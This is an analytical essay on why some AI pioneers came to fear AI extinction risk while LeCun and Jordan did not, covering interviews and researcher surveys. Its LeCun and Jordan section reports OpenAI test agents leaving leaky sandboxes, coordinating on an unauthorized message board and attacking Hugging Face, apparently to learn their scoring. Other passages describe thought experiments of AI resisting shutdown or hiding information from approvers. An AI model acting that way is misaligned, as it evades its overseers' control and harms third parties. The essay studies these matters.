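Bengio came closest to dismissing the risk in his 2016 interview with Knight. He said that people were grossly overestimating progress, that machines were "dumb", and that AI improving itself beyond control was "not how AI is built these days." But when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, he said "Absolutely". He also said he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. The magazine, not Bengio, wrote the line above the interview that accuses worried people of misunderstanding computer science. A forum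 reader who commented on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* counted him among researchers who thought advanced AI was far off but approved of work on long-term safety. By the 2019 thread, he was pressing LeCun to take Russell's point seriously.

Hinton had even less to retract. His remarks in 2015 were already gloomier than those of many people who now do outreach, though he thought the danger was further off. He described himself on WNYC as "a latecomer to worrying about the risks", and Rothman said on the same program that Hinton had once thought it might take a hundred years for AI to get as far as it had by 2023, which would have left plenty of time.

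Neither Bengio nor Hinton was an entrenched skeptic, so their reversals are poor evidence that outreach can convert one. Mostly they revised a forecast, which scientists can do without admitting that they reasoned badly. LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether the argument for danger was sound, so a reversal would be harder for LeCun.

Bengio and Hinton did have other things to lose. Aaron Brindle, who had handled Hinton's press at Google, warned him that joining the prophets of doom could overshadow everything else he had achieved. Hinton told Toronto Life that he didn't care about his legacy, because "you can't take it with you when you're dead."

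Hinton was also near retirement, which made it easier for him to speak out. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so that he could talk to the New York Times. Many reports in May 2023 said instead that he had resigned in order to speak, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he could not discuss safety freely while Google paid him. Bengio, unlike most of his peers, had stayed in academia, so he had no company that his statements might embarrass.

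This suggests a third group that outreach could target. Some eminent researchers have never campaigned against the idea of AI risk, already accept that controlling smarter machines would be hard, and are unconcerned only because they think such machines are far off. New evidence about AI progress could change their minds quickly. In 2015, anyone who asked Hinton only when such machines would arrive could easily have mistaken him for a skeptic.

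### What the reversals led to

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed it, as did executives of the leading AI companies. Krueger, a former student of Bengio's, told the Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated it. Researchers of Bengio's generation gave it much of its authority. Outreach to followers and outreach to leaders can evidently work together, though in this case that depended on leaders who were already worried.

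Hinton's announcement attracted far more attention than Bengio's signature had, because a famous man's resignation is an easier story to tell than one name among thousands on a letter. In early May, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* still reported that Bengio and LeCun did "not quite agree" with Hinton. Time corrected a profile that had dated Bengio's first warning to May instead of March.

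Hinton received more than a thousand interview requests within months. He had a two-and-a-half-hour dinner with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, took a call from a senior European commissioner, and spoke to American senators and the White House. Toronto Life reports that the dinner helped inform a voluntary Canadian code of conduct for AI companies, the most specific effect on policy that anyone attributes to him. The government hoped to make the rules binding, but its bill to do so lapsed in January 2025. Hinton also used his access to raise concerns other than extinction. In Downing Street he told the British prime minister's advisers to consider a universal basic income because of the jobs that AI would eliminate.

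Hinton and Bengio disagreed about the pause letter. Hinton declined to sign it because he thought China would not stop, and he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He wanted companies to keep developing AI but to spend comparable resources on safety. In October 2023 the two men and 22 other experts asked the leading companies to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety.

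Hinton has continued to warn people about AI since then. His 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics gave journalists another reason to report his warnings, as Fortune (2024) did. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes his campaign to convince governments, companies and citizens. He told Zhao that he was too old for research and now saw warning people as his mission. He has also warned audiences at the Toronto lectures named after him.

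Bengio has put more effort into institutions and research. He testified before the United States Senate in July 2023, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park that November. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that can explain and predict things without pursuing its own goals. His change of mind therefore redirected his technical work as well as adding a voice to the debate. He is less satisfied with his effect on the public, and said in his TED talk that when he shares his concerns, people seem to hear "Another day, another apocalyptic prediction."

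The publicity also harmed at least one person. A mother in Oxfordshire wrote to Hinton that her 17-year-old daughter had not slept for four days after reading everything he had said. He replied that the future was very uncertain and that some of the brightest researchers were working on the problem. He told Toronto Life that staying silent would be irresponsible given what he believed, but that speaking out "also has a lot of negative effects."

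### How much depended on their eminence

Much of this would have happened without them. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and governments would have taken an interest in AI whatever Hinton did. The pause letter came out before his announcement and had more than 27,000 signatures by the time Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reported on his first talks. Hinton recalled that in July the White House told him, before it told Congress, that several companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. This shows that officials valued him, but the agreement already existed. Nobody has identified a law or company decision that clearly would not exist if he had retired quietly.

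Bengio's reputation did not stop the race either. He was one of the pause letter's leading signatories, and as he said himself, nobody paused.

Bengio and Hinton's eminence probably mattered more inside the field than outside it. Duvenaud told Toronto Life that critics had consistently dismissed the open letters of early 2023 as the work of "a bunch of weird nerds". When he moved into AI safety, he had feared for his own career and for his students' chances of finding jobs. Hinton is much harder to dismiss as an outsider. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who advises DeepMind, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" and said that people take notice when someone changes sides because it is so rare. This fits the idea that a reversal makes it safer for other researchers to speak. But Duvenaud was already working on the problem, and ChatGPT was making the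 subject more respectable in the same months, so we can't separate the two effects from their testimony.

People who work closely with a leading researcher don't always share that researcher's views. Nick Frosst, who co-founded the AI company Cohere, was Hinton's first employee at Google Brain in Toronto and says they agree on most things. But he thinks Hinton overestimates how fast AI will progress and that today's language models "don't have the potential to go rogue". He also objects that talk of extinction makes it hard to discuss anything else, including what will happen to jobs.

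Hinton also failed to persuade Shalev Lifshitz, a student who questioned him after a talk in Toronto that October. Lifshitz disputed whether chatbots really understand what they are doing. He said afterwards that Hinton had made very interesting points, but that he himself was still on the fence. Two people cannot show how the rest of the field responded, but they are a reason for caution about how many colleagues would follow a leader who changed sides.

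LeCun did not change his mind, although he had worked alongside both men for decades and had seen the same chatbots. By October 2023, he was publicly playing down Hinton's warnings (CP24, 2023).

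## Why Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan have not changed their positions

In late 2026, after three more years of AI progress since Bengio and Hinton changed sides, LeCun was as dismissive as ever. He told Forlini in the Fortune interview of 1 October that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. On 12 October he told a meeting in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current systems were not smart enough to control people, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. He said developing AI would be safer than building jets if developers had proper safety standards, much as he had argued in Toronto. He also thought AI improves too gradually and in too many separate fields for a superhuman system to appear suddenly and rule the world.

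Michael I. Jordan is a pioneer of machine learning who spent much of his career at Berkeley and now works at Inria, France's national computer science institute. In an interview with the newspaper Libération, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 4 October). He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks letting it dominate public debate is "very, very harmful".

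LeCun and Jordan are skeptical for different reasons. LeCun accepts that people may eventually build minds that surpass their own, probably over decades, as Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) records, and he expects engineers to control them. Jordan doubts the idea of a single superior mind. He told Schrepel, in the podcast *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, that one model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense, because people keep much of what they know local for privacy or competition. That is a better reason to doubt that an AI could know everything than to doubt that people could lose control of one, since an agent needs to know only a few things to break into a computer.

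### How they explain the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, the evaluator named in one of the 2023 crux questions, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

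LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, for being "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan also blamed bad engineering, but described the agents differently. He told Cerf that OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

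LeCun's explanation is closer to the worried side's than he makes it sound. OpenAI asked its agents to do well in a test, and nobody asked them to attack another company. Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its designers ask. A few days before LeCun, Hinton described current systems in almost the same way, saying that their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". But he concluded that they might derive sub-goals that lead them to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

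The incident fits less well with LeCun's 2019 replies to Russell, which assumed that AI's designers would be competent. OpenAI did have a safeguard, and it leaked. LeCun now says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. So he thinks less of the people building AI, but he has not raised his estimate of the danger. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint that week, and gave it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world".

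A skeptic can consistently see such an incident and barely move. Suppose somebody puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and thinks that a break-in like this was 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if it isn't, because careless companies have accidents either way. The estimate should then rise to

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.6) = 0.15%.

But somebody who had trusted the designers, as LeCun did in 2019, would have thought the break-in much less likely in a safe world. If they had put its probability at 10% instead of 60%, their estimate should rise ninefold, to 0.9%. These numbers are invented, and 0.9% is still low, but they illustrate why "the engineers were incompetent" is a good reason to stay calm only for someone who had expected incompetent engineers.

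### What a reversal would cost them

LeCun and Jordan may have kept their opinions for psychological reasons, or because those opinions are right. If concern for his reputation makes it harder for LeCun to change his mind, the same may be true of Bengio and Hinton, who now have reputations to protect as well.

LeCun has a large financial stake in his view. He left Meta after 12 years, according to Fortune (2025), and founded AMI Labs to develop "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave and predict the effects of their actions. *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026) reports that AMI Labs raised 890 million euros in its first funding round. The following month, he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". If he announced that those models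 were about to become dangerously intelligent, his investors might question their decision to fund an alternative.

"Don't listen to CEOs," he said, because they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful (quoted in Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'*, 2026). His own claims deserve the same discount, because he has an interest in making those products seem limited.

However, that interest doesn't explain why he dismisses the danger. A company selling a safer kind of AI could profit from warning people that its rivals' products might kill them. LeCun does call language models unsafe, but it's calling them intelligent that would hurt his business. He was also making most of these arguments in 2019, long before he had a company, so AMI Labs can't be the original reason for his position, though it may now make that position harder to abandon.

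Jordan is a useful comparison with LeCun because he has no rival AI company to defend in the interview. At 70, he is an emeritus professor with a post at a public institute, and Hinton was in a similar position when he found it easy to speak out. If money or career were the main obstacle, Jordan should have been easier to persuade than LeCun. But Jordan does have a public record, including two 2019 articles, mentioned by Cerf, in which he objected to the term "artificial intelligence". Jordan says he knew then that the term would create hysteria.

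The classic evidence that a record makes people harder to move comes from the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They asked 101 students to match the lengths of lines after learning what other members of their group had supposedly answered. On 24 of the trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Some students first committed themselves to an answer of their own, in one of three ways. When nobody could tell who had given which answer, they followed the group this often:

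| What the student did before learning the others' answers | Errors that followed the group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| Wrote an answer on an erasable pad and wiped it off | 16% |
| Wrote an answer on paper, to throw away later | 6% |
| Wrote an answer on paper and signed it, to hand in | 6% |

Writing an answer down made a large difference, with no further effect from signing it, though a modest effect could have gone unnoticed with only about a dozen students in each group. The result still suggests that people stick to a position partly to stay consistent with themselves. If so, a private conversation would not remove the whole obstacle.

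The students who stuck to their answers were also right. Commitment helped them keep a correct judgement when the group was wrong, and LeCun could fairly say the same of himself. But the experiment tested resistance to other people's opinions, not to new evidence, and the students had held their opinions for a few seconds rather than a few decades. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) replicated the basic group pressure in Switzerland, where participants followed a wrong majority about a third of the time. It did not vary commitment, so it supports the 1955 study's premise that people yield to a group more than its finding that commitment makes them yield less.

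### A technical view older than the company

LeCun's own explanation is that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build the machines that will replace them so that people stay in control. The first half has been stable for years. In slides for a talk in July 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote that such models were "doomed", and gave a short mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

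*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and can never be corrected. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof a mathematician found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even if each line were a single token, and only one token in a million were wrong, the formula would give such a proof about 1 chance in 24 million of being correct. The formula doesn't apply here because it leaves out checking and repair. LeCun might fairly answer that adding them is the "major redesign" he called necessary in his slides, but in that case the redesign already exists and is still built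 around a language model.

LeCun has adjusted some details. The 2023 slides listed mathematics, reasoning and planning among the things language models were not good for. According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul, a month before the Riemann proof, that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that, after the proof, he remarked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence.

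LeCun may be applying the same standard as before. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that, while still at Meta, he called language models useful and a dead end only for someone who wanted human-level AI. A proof about prime numbers doesn't refute a claim about understanding the physical world. But it is unclear why driving should be the test of danger, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to drive. If a dangerous AI would mainly need to write software, find security flaws and do research, LeCun's exception covers much of what people concerned about AI fear.

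The second half of his view, about control, matters more for extinction and has changed more. In 2019 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that asking how to design an autonomous machine's objective was "a little too abstract" until somebody had an idea of how to build one. He has since proposed a design of his own, and his case now depends mostly on that design being safe. His statements about existing models are harder to reconcile. In the 2023 slides he calls them "not controllable", but he told the audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. He may mean that fine-tuning is good enough for systems he considers too limited to do much harm.

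Jordan's technical complaints are different. He told Schrepel that language models have no error bars, so they sound equally certain whatever the input and don't indicate how reliable an answer is. In a May 2026 interview, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, he discussed safety as a property of the whole system. These are serious concerns about AI, and outreach to Jordan could start with them because he already cares about them.

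### Distrust of the people giving the warning

LeCun and Jordan both discuss the people worried about AI at least as much as the worries themselves. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have done much of the work on AI risk. He called the movement "super toxic", accused its adherents in AI laboratories of "paranoia", and described Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "deluded".

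Some of this hostility comes from a dispute over open models, which anybody can download and modify. At VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He compared people who would block the technology as too dangerous to those who resisted the printing press. While at Meta, he had argued vehemently for releasing its Llama 2 model openly, so he may hear a warning about extinction as the start of an argument for banning open models.

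Jordan criticizes younger people. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone. Jordan told Cerf that the young people at companies like Anthropic are naive, that many come from the humanities and don't do engineering, and that they resign to get attention and feel virtuous while keeping their stock options. When Cerf asked whether young researchers shared Coxon's concern, Jordan replied, "Not among researchers". He overlooks the minority who gave high estimates in the 2023 survey, though few researchers name extinction as their main worry.

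People's motives matter when the only evidence is their word. An employee who says "I'm on the inside, and I can see it" (Jordan's paraphrase of Coxon) is asking for trust, so it is reasonable to ask whether he deserves it. But motives don't matter to an argument that anyone can check, such as Russell's.

Distrust also doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio failed to persuade LeCun or Jordan, since neither Hinton nor Bengio is a 25-year-old philosopher or the head of a company selling chatbots. Jordan made a partial exception for Bengio, whom he called "a little different" because he does practical work on safety. He was harsher about Hinton, with whom he published a paper in 1991. He complained that Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people, and said that no step in Hinton's argument was credible.

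Jordan's summary of Hinton's argument begins with the claim that we have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, but Hinton's argument rests on how digital networks differ from brains. The next step, copying a network and combining what the copies learn, is ordinary practice. Jordan would have a better case against the last step, from shared learning to superintelligence, but he didn't say what was wrong with it. He might have done so in a longer conversation. He seems to have given the argument little time, perhaps out of distrust, since few people study the details of a view they consider science fiction.

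### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Further interviews won't show which of the three explanations is right, because LeCun and Jordan would keep saying much the same things in public under any of them.

If LeCun and Jordan hold their positions mainly because reversing would hurt their reputations, they should be more worried in private than in print. An anonymous forecast would test this, although two such recognisable people might not trust the anonymity. The Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics offer indirect evidence, since they hardly changed their views even under aliases. Skeptics can evidently hold their positions without a public reputation to protect, even if LeCun's reputation adds to his resistance.

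The technical explanation makes predictions that could be written down now. LeCun could say which abilities a system built around a language model would need before he changed his mind, and driving is an obvious candidate. If such a system learned to drive and he then named another missing ability, the technical view would look more like a way to defend his position than his reason for holding it. Testing the design he favours would be even more informative. Suppose AMI Labs gave a capable system a goal and a set of guardrails, and independent testers found that it regularly achieved the goal by getting around them. If LeCun's confidence rests on the design, that result should make him more worried.

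An experimenter could test whether distrust of the source affects researchers' judgment by showing them all the same argument, attributed to an Anthropic employee for half of them and to an academic with no ties to the company for the rest. The participants would have to be Jordan's and LeCun's students and colleagues, because two people are too few for an experiment. A large difference in how convincing the two groups found the argument would mean that people planning outreach should choose the speaker before they work on the message.

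### The February 2026 dispute with Bengio over goals

A version of the last test occurred naturally in February 2026, when LeCun responded to Bengio, whom he respects. Both spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, where Bengio proposed AI systems modelled on an idealised human scientist, which would make predictions without having any goals, because goals might give them dangerous drives. LeCun replied in a Facebook post, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces.

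LeCun wrote that he disagreed with "the whole premise", because no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text, which is the opposite of Bengio's reason. His alternative is a system that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", with guardrails it must obey by construction.

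This would improve on the penalty in the coffee example, which failed when the coffee was valuable enough to outweigh it. A guardrail works differently, because it removes the option of disabling the human altogether. The robot's rule becomes:

choose the plan with the highest expected reward, among plans that break no guardrail.

The robot now accepts the risk of being switched off, however valuable the coffee is. LeCun's design therefore solves the problem of setting the right penalty, but designers still have to think of every guardrail the robot needs. A guardrail against harming the human, for example, may still allow the robot to lock the door to the room with the switch. The system also has to predict correctly which plans would break a guardrail.

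LeCun's account of the Hugging Face break-in raises a problem for his own position. If those agents did exactly what they were asked and got out through a leak, they behaved as a system built to fulfil its goals would when its guardrails had a gap. He can reply that a rule inside the planning process is stronger than a barrier around it, and he may be right. But the incident is still a reason to demand very good evidence that the rules are complete.

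Bengio's system would predict what happens if somebody locks the door, but would get no reward for having it locked. LeCun's objection to this is partly about words, since predicting accurately is itself an objective. Their substantive disagreement is over whether a machine should be rewarded for changing the world. LeCun is right that people want machines that act. A company could also turn Bengio's predictor into an agent by attaching it to a program that picks whichever action has the best predicted result.

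LeCun and Bengio were a little closer on current AI and its likely progress than they are on extinction. They agreed that the dominant kind of AI is unsafe, but LeCun had already said so before the debate in Toronto, so the debate did not produce this agreement. Neither expected a single moment at which machines overtake people. Bengio told the summit that we can "escape this vision of an AGI moment" if AI stays very good at some tasks and bad at others, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). But he concluded that dangerous abilities might exist already and that scientists should test for them, while LeCun takes gradual progress as a reason for calm.

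The post is also much more civil than LeCun's comments about Amodei. This may be partly because the subject is technical, and partly because Bengio is an old colleague while Amodei is a competitor. LeCun was fairly polite to Bengio even when they argued about extinction in 2019, which suggests that the person matters more than the subject.

LeCun probably wrote mainly for onlookers. He summarized Bengio's position in three sentences before rejecting it, though Bengio did not need the summary, and finished by naming his own approach, "objective-driven AI architectures". His readers on Facebook could include students and engineers who might work on either design. The blogger who reproduced the post, a different kind of onlooker, asked a chatbot to evaluate it, and the chatbot replied that both positions had merit.

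## Interviews, reading tests and surveys with ordinary researchers

Most machine learning researchers have no public position on extinction to defend, and they are much easier to reach than LeCun or Jordan. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes sending cold emails and paying people for a video call of 40 to 60 minutes.

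Most of the interviewees were early in their careers, so they had much more in common with a famous skeptic's students than with the skeptic. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, only three were full professors, and the median age was about 30.

### What Gates told them and how they replied

Gates first asked whether people would ever build AI that could do every human job, including a chief executive's or a scientist's. At some point in the conversation, 73 interviewees said yes and 30 said no, and some said both. The most common reason for saying no was that current progress did not seem to lead to such AI. ChatGPT came out later that year, so this reason is weaker now.

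Gates then explained the alignment problem with the example of an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so the machine may do something harmful that nobody intended. To explain instrumental convergence, Gates added that the AI notices its plans fail whenever somebody shuts it down. If people approve its plans from a one-page memo, it can get them approved by leaving information out.

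Of the 91 people who responded to the argument about shutdown, 55 called it valid at some point and 51 called it invalid at some point, so at least 15 said both. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 accepted it at some point. For each argument, about two in five people heard it from a friendly, well-informed interviewer and never accepted it, so lack of explanation can't be the only reason researchers are unconcerned. The counts are approximate because one person labelled most of the transcripts and nobody systematically checked the labels.

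The usual objections were similar to LeCun's replies to Russell. Interviewees said that designers would not write an objective that rewarded resisting shutdown, that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine, and that testing would catch problems before release. Some said that alignment need not be perfect, or that people are not well aligned with each other either. Seventeen were more worried about misuse. An engineer can think of all these objections without having heard of LeCun, so even if LeCun changed his mind, his colleagues would still want to know what was wrong with the objections.

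### What lasted five months

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees again, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new at work. This follow-up is unusually good evidence because it came after five months and had a 95% response rate, whereas the Harvard poll in 2026 measured opinion within about an hour.

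Its main weakness is that Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had changed. About 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. An unconvinced researcher who answered yes may have become more worried, found the subject interesting, or become more certain that the worry was silly.

Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If everyone who wasn't asked would have said no, the share would be 25%. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that people who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), and recommends the question as a quick test of how a conversation went. However,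 each person gave both answers to the same friendly interviewer, so politeness could explain part of the correlation.

Expressing interest in safety research seems to be a poor predictor of action. During the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested. Of the 11 who answered the later question about new actions, none reported any. This may be chance, since it would happen about one time in six if each person had a 15% chance of reporting an action. But it is a reason to be cautious about counting expressions of interest at the end of a conversation as successes.

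The 97 calls took between 65 and 97 hours in total, not counting preparation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median skeptic spent 80 hours, and the skeptics' median estimate barely moved. The results can't be compared directly, because the figure for the calls counts any reported change, while the project's estimate is a probability. Still, an hour with a researcher who has not thought much about the subject seems to do more than an extra hour with someone who has already considered and rejected the case.

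### What Marius Hobbhahn found worked

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is based on less formal conversations. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, had between 100 and 200 of them, depending on whether chats in front of a poster count. Most were with other doctoral students.

Hobbhahn found people more open than he had expected, as long as he did not start with extinction. People who heard about extinction first tended to think he was seeking attention or was not serious. He did better by starting with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to find out why a neural network gives a particular answer, and then asking what might go wrong if a much more capable system had the same problem. Afterwards he sent people papers, because academics tended not to take blog posts seriously.

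He also stopped trying to convince people and started explaining why some researchers were worried. When he was trying to convince them, nearly every conversation felt like a failure, and he was less willing to consider criticism because he had assumed he was right. The conversations also became more useful to him after the change, because people pointed out missing steps in his reasoning and told him about academic work on robustness and interpretability that he had not known.

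Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on. Doctoral students need publications, and they knew that safety research might not get them any. Hobbhahn therefore suggested topics close to their existing work, such as reward design for people who trained systems by reward. Gates's interviewees had asked for the same thing. But Hobbhahn noticed that some people responded by describing their existing research as safety research, which he admits he had also done.

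Hobbhahn did not keep systematic records, so his advice depends on his memory and judgement. He thought conversations had become easier over about three years, but in that time he had also gained experience and status, and AI had improved. He knows people who entered the field because of conversations with him, though he does not say how many.

### The reading test

Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, tested some of the same ideas by asking 28 randomly selected conference authors to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one on scales from 1 to 7. Part of *More Is Different for AI*, a series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first overall. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra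 on why alignment could be hard. People already worried about AI often recommend Cotra's and Carlsmith's work to newcomers.

The participants preferred technical material by machine learning researchers, but they didn't necessarily reject every philosophical idea, since Steinhardt's series compares an engineering approach to AI safety with a philosophical one that uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. They may have been more willing to consider thought experiments when a colleague connected them to current research. The ranking is only rough, because everybody received the introductions in the same order, which can affect ratings, and because one of the best-liked was a talk by Gates, whom participants may not have wanted to offend.

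Gates and Burns also measured whether people liked the material, not whether it changed their minds. One reader of the results pointed out that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about extinction. A gentler introduction may be popular because its claims are easier to accept, and it may interest people in problems that have little to do with extinction. Hobbhahn's approach has the same problem, since a researcher can agree that neural networks are hard to interpret without agreeing that AI might kill everyone.

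### Whether senior researchers are harder to persuade

Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive. He offers three explanations: their status depends on their current field, they had more experience than he did, and they had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing. He also warns that he spoke to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued.

Gates likewise expected established researchers to resist more, but the interview data suggest the opposite. People who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers somebody has written, and tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 in a group of 67). Age made little difference. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance, and citation habits differ between subfields.

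These results are compatible if Hobbhahn's professors were reacting partly to him. A professor can easily dismiss a student from the same department, but a Stanford researcher who is paying for a scheduled hour will at least be able to finish the argument. Neither sample includes many people as eminent as LeCun, but success alone does not seem to make researchers dismissive. A public record of opposing the idea is more likely to be the obstacle, and most successful researchers do not have one.

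### What Field's survey says about familiarity

Field tried to find out whether researchers are unconcerned because they do not know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which also funded the survey. Respondents first rated how well they knew several terms from AI safety and ordinary machine learning.

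| Term | Had never heard of it or knew only the name |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

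The last row is a reason not to read too much into the others. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what most machine learning researchers do every day. Many evidently use the method without knowing its name. Instrumental convergence is similar. Although 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, only 37% knew more than the name of the concept. So at least 14% accepted something close to the idea without being familiar with the term.

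Agreement with broad statements is also hard to interpret. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% agreed that human-level AI (which Field defined as AI better at science than the best scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that less advanced AI could cause, such as a failure in a weapons system, so the 77% doesn't measure concern about losing control of AI.

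The link between knowing the safety terms and being worried was also weak. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation).

A few safety researchers could produce most of that correlation. Suppose that familiarity has nothing to do with opinion among safety researchers, or among everyone else, but that the two groups differ on both. The correlation across the whole sample is then

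−*s*(1 − *s*) × *F* × *D* / (σ*F* × σ*D*),

where *s* is the share of safety researchers, *F* is how much more familiar they are with the term, *D* is how much less they agree that the risks are overstated, and σ*F* and σ*D* are the standard deviations of the two ratings. From Field's results, *s* is about 0.09, *D* is about 1.7 points and σ*D* is 1.19. If *F* is 2 points and σ*F* is 1.3, which are guesses, the correlation is

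−0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.7 / (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.18.

In this example, teaching the term to everybody else would not change anyone's mind. The group of safety researchers is also tiny, probably seven people, since every average that Field gives for their opinions is a multiple of one-seventh.

Other explanations don't involve teaching either. People who find the first argument unconvincing may stop reading before they learn the vocabulary, and people who expect advanced AI soon have reason both to worry and to read about it.

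Field included a small experiment that tested the effect of explanation more directly. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the same nine statements again. Three were warnings by Russell, Bill Joy (a computer scientist) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (a former OpenAI researcher). The fourth was a Wired article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction or human-level AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Respondents rated Russell's text the most convincing.

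The experiment was too small to support Field's view that the lack of change may mean researchers hold robust worldviews. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a simple comparison between two groups of 22 would usually miss a difference smaller than about one point on the five-point scale. Few people would move a whole point after reading for less than five minutes. The result is some evidence that a short article won't transform opinion, but it doesn't show whether an hour's conversation or a course would.

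### Whether the field moved in 2023

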